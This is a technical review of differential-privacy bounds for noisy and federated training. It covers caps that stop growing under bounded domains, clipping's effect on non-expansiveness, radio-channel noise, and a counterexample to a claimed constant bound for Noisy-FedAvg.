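Composition gives T × Delta²/s², which is smaller until the burn-in ends at T = 4D/Delta. If D/Delta isn't a whole number, Bok and colleagues round it up, which changes the result very little. The projection adds no privacy loss because it is non-expansive and doesn't depend on anyone's data. The third run and the choice of k exist only in the proof, so the server doesn't have to change its training to benefit from them.

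### What the cap is worth in user-level training

Suppose 1,000 users take part in every round, the clipping threshold is C = 1, the server adds the whole average update to the model (a server step of 1) and the domain has diameter D = 10. Removing Alice can shift the average by Delta = 0.001, and the noise in each coordinate is s = 0.001z, where z is the noise multiplier. The cap is

mu = √(4 × 10 × 0.001) / (0.001 × z) = 200/z

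The burn-in is 4 × 10/0.001 = 40,000 rounds. With z = 10, the cap is mu = 20, which gives no meaningful protection because an attacker with the final model could be practically certain whether Alice took part. The bound also depends on k, as these values for z = 10 show.

| Rounds looked back, k | Bound on mu |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.8 |
| 2,500 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 20 |
| 40,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 34.8 |

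Real training runs are much shorter than the burn-in. McMahan and colleagues trained the Reddit model for 5,000 rounds, and the Gboard runs lasted between 530 and 5,000 rounds. At 5,000 rounds with everyone taking part in every round, composition gives mu = 7.1, well below the cap. The cap would help only if training lasted at least eight times as long.

In terms of the training settings, and with a server step of 1, the cap is

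mu = (2/z) × √(D × m / C)

where m is the number of users per round. To bring it down to 1 in the example, z would have to be 200, which puts noise of 0.2 into every coordinate of an average update whose total length is at most 1. Alternatively, D would have to be 0.025, so that a single clipped update could be 40 times as long as the domain is wide. A smaller server step makes the cap worse, because it shrinks the noise as well as Alice's influence.

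D = 10 is also very small for a large model. With noise of 0.01 in each of the Reddit model's 1.35 million parameters, the noise vector of a single round has length 11.6, more than the width of the domain. Over 5,000 rounds, the noise alone would move an unconstrained model by about 820. With D = 820, the cap is mu = 181 and the burn-in is 3.3 million rounds. The number of parameters isn't in the formula for the cap, but it affects the cap because a useful domain has to be wide enough for the noise in all of them.

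Choosing users at random and in secret gives a much better cap. Bok and colleagues' theorem for random batches uses one half of the noise to hide the gap D and the other half to hide Alice's occasional updates. With a million users, 1,000 of whom join each round, z = 10, and Delta, s and D as before, looking back about 4.4 million rounds gives a cap of roughly mu = 0.95, which is borderline protection. But composition with secret sampling gives a mu of only 0.007 at 5,000 rounds, and its mu stays below the cap until about 80 million rounds, which is longer than anyone trains.

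Amplification by iteration can be useful much sooner when users take turns. In Google's 2026 English model, a phone takes part at most three times in 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. With independent noise at z = 10, composing the three participations gives mu = √3/10 ≈ 0.17. If every round were non-expansive and only the final model were released, more than 1,800 later rounds of noise would hide each of the first two participations. Only a participation in the last round would add its full 0.1, so the total would be about 0.1. This doesn't need a bounded domain or a burn-in. However, the calculation doesn't apply to the real model, because Google's system uses correlated noise and trains a neural network.

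In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that even tight bounds of this kind on the final model can have limited practical value. The bounds, they write, need a large strong-convexity constant or a very smooth loss, or hide constants that could make them meaningless at realistic sizes. Bok and colleagues removed the hidden constants, but the cap is still too high in the example.

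### The conditions on training

The cap applies only against someone who sees the final model and no earlier one. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out sharing intermediate models, a standard step in federated learning. If an observer has the last two models, only one round of noise hides Alice's final update. Training inside trusted hardware could keep the intermediate models secret.

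The server also has to project the model onto the domain after adding the noise, which ordinary DP-FedAvg doesn't do. Without projection, a linear loss lets Alice push the model in the same direction every round, and mu returns to √T/z. Altschuler and Talwar consider a bounded domain a mild requirement, since accuracy guarantees for convex training already depend on a similar distance. The domain's exact size matters for privacy, because the cap grows with √D.

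If M is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the model moves, a gradient step on a convex loss is non-expansive for step sizes up to 2/M. A larger step can push models apart. On the loss Mx²/2, for example, a step size of 3/M sends x to −2x, which doubles the distance between any two models. But very small steps lengthen the burn-in. When the step size falls over time as 1/T^p, with p between 0 and 1, Altschuler and Talwar's bound on the Rényi cost keeps growing after burn-in. It grows in proportion to T^p, which is slower than composition but still without limit.

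The loss also has to be convex, and a neural network's loss isn't. When two models are on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss, a gradient step can move them farther apart, toward different minima. Altschuler and Talwar wrote that convexity appeared to be essential, but Watkins and Arora cite later work that gets a constant bound from a bounded domain and a milder smoothness condition.

### Whether a clipped round is non-expansive

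These proofs cover single gradient steps, but without clipping the argument extends to whole federated rounds. If each local step is non-expansive, so are K of them in a row, and so is the average over users. Removing Alice replaces her part of the average with the old model, and leaving the model unchanged is also non-expansive. A server step size above 1 can break this, because it moves the model beyond the average of the users' results.

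Clipping the whole update can also make a step move two models further apart, even with one user, one local step and a convex loss. For example, the loss x²/2 + y²/20 on two parameters, x and y, has gradient (x, y/10), and a step of size 1 is well within the limit. The models (10, 100) and (20, 110) are 14.14 apart. Without clipping, the step takes them to (0, 90) and (0, 99), which are 9 apart. With clipping at C = 1, it takes them to (9.29, 99.29) and (19.12, 109.52), which are 14.18 apart.

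Both updates now have length 1, but they point in different directions. The first model moves farther down in y than the second, so the gap in y grows by more than the gap in x shrinks.

Even a 0.3% increase in distance per round can compound over thousands of rounds. Bok and colleagues' general theorem allows for rounds that stretch distances by a fixed factor. If every round in the example could stretch them by 0.3%, the best bound would use only about the last 1,150 rounds, and the cap at z = 10 would rise from 20 to 80. Clipping might stretch distances by more than 0.3% in other cases.

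In logistic regression, the gradient of one record is a number times the record's feature vector. Clipping the gradient limits the size of that number without changing the direction, and the result is still the gradient of a convex loss. This argument applies to clipping each record's gradient separately, but not to clipping an update that combines many records.

Alternatively, the designer can make sure clipping never happens. If every gradient has length at most L, an update of K steps of size η has length at most KηL. With L = 1, an update of 20 local steps of size 0.05 can't exceed a threshold of C = 1, and the cap holds with the same Delta. For neural networks, neither approach makes a round non-expansive.

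### A strongly convex bound for federated training

Bastianello, Liu and Johansson (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning through Local Training*, proved a convergent bound for their algorithm Fed-PLT, in which the users add the noise. In each round the server averages one message from every user and sends back the result. Each user then takes K noisy gradient steps on its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from a reference point, which it calculates from the server's average and its own previous message. The penalty stops the local models from drifting towards their own users' data, so without noise the algorithm reaches the exact solution even with many local steps.

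The guarantee is sample-level. For a user with R records, a strong-convexity constant h, local steps of size η and noise of standard deviation τ√(2η) per step, the Rényi cost for the final model after T rounds is at most

alpha × L² / (h × τ² × R²) × (1 − e^(−hηTK/2))

where L/R is the most that one record can change the gradient. Rounds and local steps enter only through their product, TK, and the bound stays below a constant however large that gets. Bastianello and colleagues conclude that users can take as many local steps as they like to save communication, without pushing the privacy cost past that limit. Their proof assumes that every user takes part in every round.

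In their experiments, 100 users with 250 records each trained a logistic regression with h = 0.5, taking five local steps per round. Suppose L = 1, τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1. The cap is then mu = 0.08 per record, which composition would reach after 80 local steps, or 16 rounds. Strong convexity makes the burn-in much shorter than the 40,000 rounds in the earlier example. But the cap covers only one record. If a user's 250 records all belong to the same person, the group rule gives mu = 20, which offers practically no protection.

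The bound also doesn't apply to the server, which can calculate a user's local model after every round from that user's successive messages and the averages between them. Only an outsider who receives the finished model fits the assumption.

The analysis may also have a gap. One record affects a user's training directly, through the gradient, and indirectly, because it changed the user's earlier models and therefore the reference point. The formula includes L for the direct effect but has no term for the indirect one.

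Bastianello and colleagues suggest clipping the gradients when the loss doesn't limit them, but this conflicts with strong convexity. The gradient of a strongly convex loss grows with distance from the minimum, so more distant models move back faster and the distance between models shrinks. The proof relies on this shrinking. After clipping, two distant models in the same direction move by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. The paper's test problem avoids the conflict because the penalty is the same for every record and cancels out when one record replaces another.

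## Federated learning over radio channels, with a user-level bound that stops growing

The caps on privacy cost for noisy gradient descent require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. A bounded domain can provide a cap without convexity. If no two models can be more than D apart, enough noise in the last round hides the whole gap between a run with Alice's data and a run without it, however the gap arose. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (Liang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove a user-level bound that stops growing for federated learning in which the noise comes from the radio channel.

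### Training over a shared radio channel

The simulated system has 50 devices and a base station with 100 antennas. In each round the station picks 45 devices at random and broadcasts the current model to all 50. Each chosen device takes K = 5 local steps, divides the change in its model by the step size η, clips the result to length C and transmits it as an analogue signal. As in Liu, Yan and Zhang's system, the signals add up in the air and each antenna receives its own noisy mixture. The station uses a weighted sum of the antennas' signals to update the model.

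Each device scales its signal so that all contributions count equally in the sum after the weighting. This requires exact knowledge of the channel and tight synchronisation between devices. Liang, Wen and colleagues assume both, and also that the station's broadcasts arrive without errors.

If the station uses larger antenna weights, it amplifies the noise that ends up in the model, and the devices transmit at lower power to keep the sum correct. The system can therefore reach any privacy level by lowering the devices' transmit power, and no device has to generate artificial noise. Liang, Wen and colleagues dispute Liu, Yan and Zhang's earlier conclusion that channel noise alone can't meet strict privacy requirements when the station has several antennas.

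They use "perk" to mean what Liu and Simeone called privacy for free, where the most accurate design already meets the privacy target. When it doesn't, the best design sets a minimum noise level for the whole run. The station raises the noise to that level in every round that has less and leaves the noisier rounds unchanged.

In the experiments, the devices trained a small image classifier with 582,026 parameters for 50 rounds, using 1,200 pictures of clothing per device. The private design was as accurate as one that ignored privacy when the signal was weak, and slightly less accurate when it was stronger. A version with only rough forecasts of future channels did about as well as one that knew the channels in advance.

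These results are more informative than the accompanying theorem on accuracy. The theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient, which should shrink as the model approaches a good solution. But the bound includes a term proportional to G², where G is the maximum gradient length the loss allows. The average squared length can never exceed G², so the theorem doesn't show that training makes progress.

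### A bound from the last round's noise

Let q be the share of devices active in a round, N the number of devices and σ the noise at each antenna. The cost φ_t of round t is one divided by the squared length of the antenna weights, so it is small when the noise in the model is large. Liang, Wen and colleagues prove a Rényi cost of at most

(2 × alpha × q × C² / σ²) × min(φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_T, Φ)

The sum is ordinary composition and grows with every round. Φ depends on the last round and on the domain diameter D, but not on T:

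Φ = φ_T × (1 + (1 + ηM)^K × √q × N × D / (2ηC))²

M is again the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The formula is easier to read in terms of mu. Let s be the noise in each coordinate of the new model and Delta = 2ηC/(qN) the one-user shift. The factor 2 is there because the number of active devices is fixed, so when Alice takes part, someone else sits out. The two entries then become

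mu by composition = √(q × T) × Delta / s

mu at the cap = (√q × Delta + (1 + ηM)^K × D) / s

The cap follows from the last round alone. Before it starts, the model trained with Alice's data and the model trained without it are both inside the domain, so they are at most D apart. One local step multiplies that gap by at most 1 + ηM, and K steps by at most (1 + ηM)^K. Clipping doesn't add to this, because clipping two updates never increases the distance between them, though it caused trouble in the convex proof, which needs a factor of exactly 1. Alice's last update then adds at most Delta, and noise of size s has to hide the total.

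The calculation depends only on the last round, so the cap would be the same even if the earlier rounds had run without any noise. The proof for convex losses uses the last k rounds and spreads the gap over all of them. The radio bound is the case k = 1, with the stretching added.

### Earlier bounds for non-convex losses

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, were the first to prove a convergent bound for clipped, noisy training without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. Their algorithm projects the model onto a domain of diameter D after every step. Clipping limits each step to a distance of ηC, so two models that start at most D apart are at most D + 2ηC apart after the step, for any loss function.

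They then follow delta from step to step for a fixed epsilon. Let θ be the delta of a single Gaussian release with mu = (D + 2ηC)/s, and p the chance that a step uses Alice's record. They prove

new delta ≤ (1 − p) × θ × old delta + p × θ

When a step doesn't use her record, its noise shrinks the old delta by the factor θ. When it does, the step costs at most θ. After many steps the limit settles at

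delta = p × θ / (1 − (1 − p) × θ)

One illustration uses D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, s = 1 and p = 0.001. At epsilon = 3, θ is 0.58 and delta settles at about 0.0014 after about ten steps. If every step used the user's record, delta would equal θ, 0.58, which is no meaningful guarantee. The low delta depends almost entirely on random sampling.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, point out that with p = 1 this bound reduces to "output perturbation", where the last step's noise alone must hide a difference as large as the whole domain. They wanted a cap tighter than both output perturbation and composition. Like the convex proof, theirs uses many past steps, and it closes the gap between the two runs in a series of small jumps.

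On a non-convex loss, later steps can stretch whatever gap remains, so jumps made early in that window are worth more and the best jumps get smaller towards the end. If each step stretches distances by at most a factor g, the last k steps together can hide the gap D at a cost of

mu² = D² / (s² × (1/g² + 1/g⁴ + … + 1/g^(2k)))

before adding the cost of Alice's updates in those steps. With g = 1 the sum in brackets is k, and the result is the convex one. With g = 2 it never exceeds one third, so looking back further than a few steps gains almost nothing.

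Chien and Li also allow losses whose gradient changes abruptly in places, as long as a power of the distance between models limits the change. They state that before burn-in their bound is no better than composition. One open problem they list is that neural networks have large smoothness constants when one treats all the parameters as a single vector.

The radio paper's proof builds most directly on *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the radio paper and lists federated learning as future work. Liang, Zhang and colleagues split each step's noise into two parts, one to hide Alice's record and the other to hide the gap between the models. Their cap on the Rényi cost grows with D², whereas in the convex case it grows with D. They also project the model after every step.

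Liang, Zhang and colleagues tested the bound by training an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and attacking it, using domains of diameter 20, 60 and 100. The privacy loss the attack demonstrated was smaller for smaller domains and levelled off as training went on. They present this as consistent with their theorem, but stress that an attack gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss.

However, the cap can't explain the levelling off. With their settings (step size 0.1, clipping at 20, batches of 100 and noise of 0.002) and D = 20, the bound grows for at least 25 million steps, or 250,000 passes over the data, before reaching its cap. The cap is at least mu = 100,000. The attack more likely stopped improving because the model stopped changing much.

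### How long the burn-in lasts

If every round has the same noise and all devices take part, the radio bound stops growing after

(1 + (1 + ηM)^K × D / Delta)² rounds

compared with 4D/Delta for a convex loss. The ratio D/Delta now enters squared, so a domain ten times as wide lengthens the burn-in about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

Liang, Wen and colleagues use η = 0.005 and set C² to 0.012 times the number of parameters, so C is about 83.6. With 45 of 50 devices active, Delta is 0.0186. The burn-in is about 3,300 rounds for D = 1 and 45 rounds for D = 0.1 if the stretching is negligible, and longer otherwise. The table shows each method under these settings, with q = 0.9. Methods that depend on M use M = 10, which means one round stretches distances by up to 28%.

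| Domain diameter D | Convex loss | Noise of many rounds, M = 10 (Chien and Li) | Noise of the last round, M = 10 (Liang, Wen and colleagues) | Noise of the last round, any loss (Asoodeh and Diaz's distance limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 47 | 68 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 230 | 2,300 | 5,400 | 10,900 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 206,000 | 526,000 | 378,000 |

The distance limit of D + 2ηC holds for any loss, so the bound in the last column also applies to the case in the column before it. At D = 10 the last column already gives the better bound, and for much larger M it would do so at every size in the table.

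The main experiments last 50 rounds, so the cap could have mattered only with a domain of about 0.1, where it would have removed the privacy loss of at most five rounds. With M = 10, it would have had no effect.

### What the reported epsilons mean

Liang, Wen and colleagues report epsilon divided by the square root of the number of model parameters. That square root is 763 here, so their default privacy budget of 0.1 means an epsilon of about 76, which is an equally weak guarantee for a model of any size. At delta = 0.00001 it corresponds to a mu of about 8.9, and an attacker could keep both the false positive and false negative rates below one in 100,000.

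The loss of accuracy became small at a budget of 0.15, which the paper calls "relatively strict". This budget corresponds to an epsilon of 114, or a mu of about 11.5. The experiments therefore show that radio noise reduces accuracy only slightly at privacy levels that protect practically nobody, but they don't show how much it reduces accuracy at mu = 1.

The noise levels in the main runs don't depend on the cap either. To choose the antenna weights, Liang, Wen and colleagues let D go to infinity, which leaves only the sum over rounds. They treat a finite domain in an appendix. If composition gives the smaller bound, the total noise over all rounds matters. If the cap is smaller, only the last round's noise matters, and the best design keeps the noise low until the last round and then raises it, when no later round can repair the damage to the model.

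One experiment varied the domain size D over 400 rounds, with C raised to 763 and a budget of 20, which is an epsilon of about 15,000 and a mu of about 170. As D grew, accuracy first rose, because the domain restricted the model less, and then fell, because the cap required more noise. It dropped further when the design switched from the cap to composition, then slowly recovered. If all rounds had equal noise, the switch would come at a D of about 3. Each accuracy figure is an average of three runs. The results illustrate how the optimisation behaves, but at an epsilon of 15,000 neither the cap nor composition provides meaningful privacy.

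### The discount for random participation

The Rényi privacy loss is proportional to the participation rate q, so halving the share of active devices halves the loss. Liang, Wen and colleagues reason that a given user is left out of a round with probability 1 − q, in which case the round looks the same with or without her, and is picked with probability q, in which case it looks different. They then average the privacy loss over the two cases.

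The averaging works in only one direction. Differential privacy has to limit the divergence between the run with Alice and the run without her in both orders. Rényi divergence D(P‖Q) is convex in its second argument, so averaging is valid when Q is the run with Alice. The printed proof covers only that order.

In the other order the simple factor can fail. Suppose Alice takes part with probability 0.01, and a round that includes her has mu = 3. At order alpha = 2, a round that always included her would cost 9, so the factor rule gives 0.09. For the missing order, the exact cost is

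log(1 + q² × (exp(mu²) − 1)) = log(1 + 0.0001 × 8,102) = 0.59

which is more than six times as large. A 1% chance makes an output that clearly shows Alice's update rare. When it does occur, though, it is still far more likely than it would have been without her, and Rényi divergence gives such outputs a lot of weight.

This makes little difference in the paper's experiments, where q = 0.9 and the factor lowers mu by only about 5%. Leaving it out would be a safe repair. For a system that picks 1% of its users per round, the rule would make mu ten times smaller, so using it there would require a sounder proof. In their paper on ordinary training, Liang, Zhang and colleagues also give a stronger discount, proportional to the square of the sampling rate, but only when the noise is large enough and alpha isn't too high.

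### Enforcing a bounded domain

Like Altschuler and Talwar, Liang, Wen and colleagues call the bounded domain a mild assumption. They argue that many problems naturally limit the model's parameters, and that a designer can replace an unbounded problem with a series of bounded ones with little penalty. Projecting the model after each round would also enforce the limit with little computation. For strongly convex losses whose minimum is inside the domain, Liang, Zhang and colleagues prove that a smaller D lowers both the privacy loss and their bound on the error.

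The printed algorithm for the radio system has no projection step, and the theorem doesn't apply without one. The explanation of the experiment with varying domains mentions a loss of accuracy from restricting the model, which suggests that this run did restrict it somehow.

Asoodeh and Diaz also studied training without projection, in which each step shrinks the model slightly towards zero. The model then rarely gets very far from zero, but the rare cases when it does still count towards delta. Asoodeh and Diaz could bound the privacy loss for a given number of steps, but found it unclear whether the bound converges as the number of steps grows.

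A larger problem, as with the Reddit model, is that a useful domain has to be wide enough for the noise. By the paper's formulas, an epsilon of 76 over 50 rounds requires noise of about 0.016 in each parameter per round. With 582,026 parameters, one round's noise vector has length 12, while the average update has length at most ηC = 0.42. Over 50 rounds, the noise alone moves an unrestricted model by at least 88. With D = 1, the server would have to shrink the model drastically after every round, removing most of what it had learned from the users. With D = 88, the burn-in is about 25 million rounds.

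To reach a strong privacy level such as mu = 1 through the last round's noise, the cap requires s to be at least as large as D. The noise vector is then at least 763 times as long as the domain is wide, and the finished model is almost pure noise, whether or not the server projects it. The noise vector would be no longer than the domain is wide only if mu were at least 763.

Spreading the gap over many rounds reduces the noise needed, but only if the rounds stretch distances very little. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends this analysis to training that estimates the slope of the loss from its values at nearby models, which saves memory when fine-tuning large language models. Their algorithm projects the model onto a ball in every step. They note that the bound from the last step's noise is weaker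 than composition for most practical numbers of steps. Their own bound improves on it, but for non-convex losses it has no closed formula, so an operator has to calculate it numerically.

### Who receives the intermediate models

Liang, Wen and colleagues state that their cap, like the one for the convex case, covers only an outsider who sees just the final model. But their algorithm broadcasts the new model to all 50 devices in every round, including those that aren't taking part. Anyone who controls one device therefore sees the model every round, and the only bound that applies against them is the one that sums the privacy loss over rounds.

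The condition is realistic in some settings. A company might train on sensors or wearable devices that it owns and has locked down, then publish the finished model. The user-level guarantee would protect the people wearing the devices from anyone who downloads the model. The condition isn't realistic in a public network where anyone can enrol a phone. Training in trusted hardware at the server, as Google now does for its keyboard, would hide the intermediate models. But it doesn't suit this radio system, because the devices need the current model to compute their updates, so each device would need its own protected hardware.

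The base station has more information than the devices do. Liang, Wen and colleagues exclude it from the main analysis because it schedules the devices, so no guarantee can hide Alice's participation from it. A guarantee could still hide what her data contains, for example by comparing runs in which one user's data replaces another's.

In an appendix they do consider a station that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives. They take one local step per round and let each active device contribute one record, which makes the guarantee sample-level. The result is

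(2 × alpha × q × C² / σ²) × (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_T)

The bound no longer takes a minimum with Φ. The station keeps every signal it receives, so the privacy cost grows with every round, as in the earlier wireless analyses.

Even this bound is probably too low. It keeps the discount q for random participation, although the station knows which devices it picked. It also measures Alice's exposure only in the combined signal used for training, but the station can combine its antennas' recordings differently to isolate her signal, as it can in Liu, Yan and Zhang's system. With 45 active devices at equal distances, and a station that already knows the other 44 updates, the combination that best isolates her signal gives a mu about nine times as large as the formula does.

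### The same result for single records

The unit of privacy doesn't decide whether the cost grows. The bound in the appendix on the curious station is sample-level and grows, but Chen, Liang and Tu (2026) prove a sample-level bound that levels off in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning*. In their system, the station has one antenna, and each active device sends the sum of its clipped per-record gradients once per round. The attacker sees only the final model, and the parameters stay in a domain of diameter D.

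The bound has the same form as the user-level one. Its first entry is a sum over rounds, and its second depends only on the last round and the domain. Sampling devices, and records within each device, reduces the privacy loss, and both sampling rates appear as simple factors. With a single local step, the stretching factor is only 1 + ηM. The printed update again has no projection, and a footnote justifies the bounded domain with the same arguments as the user-level paper. The paper only sketches its proofs.

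The paper evaluates the formula numerically for a dataset of eight records, with D = 0.5, C = 2, η = 0.1, M = 1, channel noise of 10 and every device taking part. Smaller domains gave a lower cap, and the bound stayed below the one from an earlier analysis based on composition. If the eight records are on eight devices and the signals arrive at unit strength, the burn-in is 144 rounds and the cap is mu = 4.8. A cap that high would not prevent an attacker from telling whether a record was in the training data.

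## Noisy-FedAvg and the claim of a constant bound without a bounded domain

The caps on privacy cost for non-convex losses, in the radio system and in ordinary noisy training, all need a bounded domain. Sun and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper tries to do without one, presenting bounds for federated training on non-convex losses that stay below a constant however many rounds training lasts. If these bounds held, an operator could keep the noise fixed and train for as long as the model kept improving.

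The paper covers four learning-rate schedules and a variant called Noisy-FedProx. For two of the schedules and for Noisy-FedProx, a simple counterexample disproves the claimed bound. For the other two schedules, the privacy loss stays below a constant, but this already follows from ordinary composition.

### The algorithm and the claimed bounds

In Noisy-FedAvg, all m clients take part in every round. Each client takes K local steps with learning rate η and clips the gradient to length C before each step. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its local model and uploads the result. The server averages the uploads, so the noise in the new model has standard deviation s = σ/√m.

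The proof compares two runs of training on datasets that differ in one sample, and it needs a limit on how far apart one round can leave the two models. Sun and colleagues split this distance into two parts. Data sensitivity is the gap that opens when both runs start the round from the same model but use different data. The gradients in each local step can differ by at most 2C, and only one of the m clients is affected, so the gap is at most

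Delta = 2 × η × K × C / m

Model sensitivity describes what happens when the runs use the same data but start from different models. A round multiplies the distance by at most the same factor as in the radio system, where M limits how fast the gradient can change:

g = (1 + ηM)^K

The privacy parameter for a single round is therefore mu_1 = Delta/s. With 100 clients, K = 5, η = 0.01, C = 10 and σ = 1, Delta is 0.01, s is 0.1 and mu_1 is 0.1.

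Sun and colleagues state their guarantee for one sample, but the limit of 2C per step holds even if the client's entire dataset changes. The same argument would therefore give the same bound for user-level privacy, without the group rule. The 2C limit is also the safe choice for a single sample, because once a step uses that sample, the local model changes and every later gradient on that client can differ.

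To combine the rounds, the proof uses the hypothetical third run from Bok and colleagues' work on convex losses, which starts with one run and finishes with the other. For a constant learning rate, the result is

mu ≤ mu_1 × √( (g + 1)/(g − 1) × (g^T − 1)/(g^T + 1) )

The second fraction approaches 1 as T grows, so the bound levels off. The table gives the claimed limit for each method as a multiple of its first-round privacy loss. Noisy-FedProx pulls the client's model, with strength κ, towards the model the client received at the start of the round.

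| Method | Learning rate in step k of round t | Claimed limit for mu / mu_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-FedAvg, constant | η | √((g + 1)/(g − 1)) |
| Noisy-FedAvg, restarting each round | η/k | the same, with a different g |
| Noisy-FedAvg, falling each round | η/t | √2 |
| Noisy-FedAvg, falling each step | η/((t − 1)K + k) | √2 |
| Noisy-FedProx | any rate that never rises | √((2κ − M)/M) |

All these bounds compare only the final models of the two runs. But Sun and colleagues say they aim to protect the global model when the server sends it back to the clients, which happens in every round. The theorems don't cover a client who saves each version.

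### A loss that slopes steadily

Oddly, the constant-rate bound gets smaller as M gets larger. With g = 1.01, the limit is 14.2 times the privacy bound for one round; with g = 2 it is 1.73 times, and with g = 10 it is 1.11 times. But M only caps how fast the gradient can change, so a loss that satisfies the assumption for one M also satisfies it for every larger M. So anyone could choose an enormous M and conclude that a thousand rounds have practically the same privacy bound as one.

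A linear loss shows how large the error is. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so it satisfies the smoothness assumption for every M, including the M that makes g = 2. The theorem covers this loss even though it is convex, because "non-convex" here means only that the proof doesn't assume convexity.

Suppose Alice's phone holds one record, whose gradient has length C and points in a fixed direction. In the neighbouring dataset, her record's gradient points the opposite way. All other clients also have linear losses. In each round, the two runs move apart by exactly Delta along Alice's direction, wherever their models happen to be. As in the earlier example where Alice sends the same update every time, the gap grows with T and the noise only with √T, so after T rounds

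mu = √T × mu_1

This is the exact cost against someone who sees only the final model. The bound fails from the second round on.

| Rounds T | Claimed upper bound for mu / mu_1, with g = 2 | True value on linear losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 10 |
| 600 | 1.73 | 24.5 |

In the example with mu_1 = 0.1, the theorem implies that an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms detects Alice's record at most about 7% of the time after 100 rounds. The true rate is 26%, which the attacker can reach just by measuring how far the finished model lies along Alice's direction.

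No practical loss slopes downwards forever, but for any given T, the loss only has to slope steadily over the region that the model visits in T rounds, and it can flatten out gradually beyond that. Alice can also have many records. If replacing one of them shifts the average by a smaller but fixed amount each round, the privacy cost starts lower but still grows with √T and eventually passes any constant.

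Earlier results support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues remark that their analysis reduces to noisy gradient descent when there is only one client. For that case, Altschuler and Talwar's lower bound shows that the privacy cost grows until it reaches a limit set by the width of the domain, so it grows without limit when the domain is unbounded.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The third run closes its gap to the target run with one jump per round. Sun and colleagues define each jump by a weight between 0 and 1, the share of the current gap that the jump closes. The privacy bound is the square root of the sum of the squared jumps, divided by s. The task is to find the series of jumps that minimizes this bound and leaves no gap at the end.

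At this point the proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a floor below which the cost can't fall, and takes that floor as the cost. The series of jumps that would reach the floor starts with a weight of

(g + 1) × g^(T−1) / (g^T + 1)

which is greater than 1 whenever g is above 1 and there are at least two rounds. For g = 2 and a long run it is 1.5. The first jump would have to cover one and a half times the distance to its target, which the definition of the weights forbids.

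Three rounds with g = 2 and Delta = 1 show what goes wrong. The supposedly optimal jumps are 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The gap after the first round is 1, so the first jump overshoots by 1/3. The calculation continues with a gap of −1/3, which it assumes the second round doubles to −2/3. Alice's data then add 1, which makes the gap 1/3, and the second jump overshoots by 1/3 again. In the third round the gap again goes from −1/3 to 1/3, and the last jump closes it exactly.

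The plan works only if each round doubles the overshoot, so that the stretching cancels part of Alice's next push. But g is only an upper limit on how much a round can stretch distances, and a round may stretch them less or not at all. On linear losses, the overshoot stays at 1/3. The second jump then happens to land on the target, and the third falls short by 2/3. The third run never joins the run it was supposed to reach, so the privacy cost computed for it doesn't apply to the real runs.

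If every weight stays between 0 and 1, any part of the gap left open can only stay the same or grow in the next round, so postponing a jump never lowers the bound. The best series therefore closes the whole gap in every round. It has T jumps of length Delta and gives a bound of √T × mu_1, the same as composition.

Starting the third run later doesn't make the result hold either, because the two real runs are already some distance apart by then and the proof needs a limit on that distance. Convex proofs get this limit from a bounded domain. Sun and colleagues start at round 0 because they expect the distance to keep growing on non-convex losses.

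The formula is correct for rounds that shrink every distance to at most half, but the paper uses it for rounds that may double distances. Replacing g by 1/g leaves the formula unchanged, so it gives the same value in both cases. When distances shrink, the weights stay below 1 and the limit is 1.73 times the privacy cost of one round, in agreement with Bok and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses.

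Sun and colleagues kept the same theorems and final step in the published version, and the ICLR record shows no correction. In an appendix on tightness, they defend starting from round 0. They argue that projection onto a bounded domain is rarely realistic, and that the resulting bound differs from Bok and colleagues' only by a constant factor. The appendix doesn't discuss whether the weights stay below 1. The claim of a constant factor can't be right for linear losses, where only the bounded domain keeps the privacy loss from growing.

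Chien and Li, whose bound for non-convex losses also uses a third run, avoid the problem by keeping the domain.

### Noisy-FedProx

Noisy-FedProx is based on FedProx, a method for clients whose data differ a lot. In each local step, the client follows its clipped gradient and also moves back towards the model it received from the server, where κ sets the strength of this pull. This keeps the local models from drifting too far apart.

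The pull keeps a client's local model within C/κ of the starting point, however many steps the client takes in a round, so one client's data can shift the average by at most 2C/(κm). Sun and colleagues are right that this removes the dependence on K. Clipping the whole update, as DP-FedAvg does, also removes it.

The bound on the cost over many rounds fails as before. On a linear loss, the client's K steps move its model by

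(C/κ) × (1 − (1 − ηκ)^K)

in the direction opposite to its gradient. This distance doesn't depend on where the round started. With ηκ = 0.1 and K = 50, it is 99.5% of the maximum, and the two runs move apart by almost 2C/(κm) in every round. After 100 rounds the cost is 9.95 times the maximum cost of one round. If κ = 2M, which a linear loss allows for any κ, the claimed limit is 1.73 times.

The pull doesn't help across rounds because each run pulls its clients towards its own latest model, so nothing brings the two runs closer together. If both runs instead pulled their clients towards the same fixed model throughout training, with κ greater than M and small enough steps, each round would multiply the distance between the runs by at most (1 − η(κ − M))^K. A constant bound would then follow from the result for shrinking rounds.

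However, a penalty that strong makes any smooth loss strongly convex, so the result is no longer about non-convex training. Apart from the noise, the clipped gradients also couldn't move the model further than C/κ from the fixed point. Neural networks have large smoothness constants, so they would need an even larger penalty, which would leave the model little room to learn.

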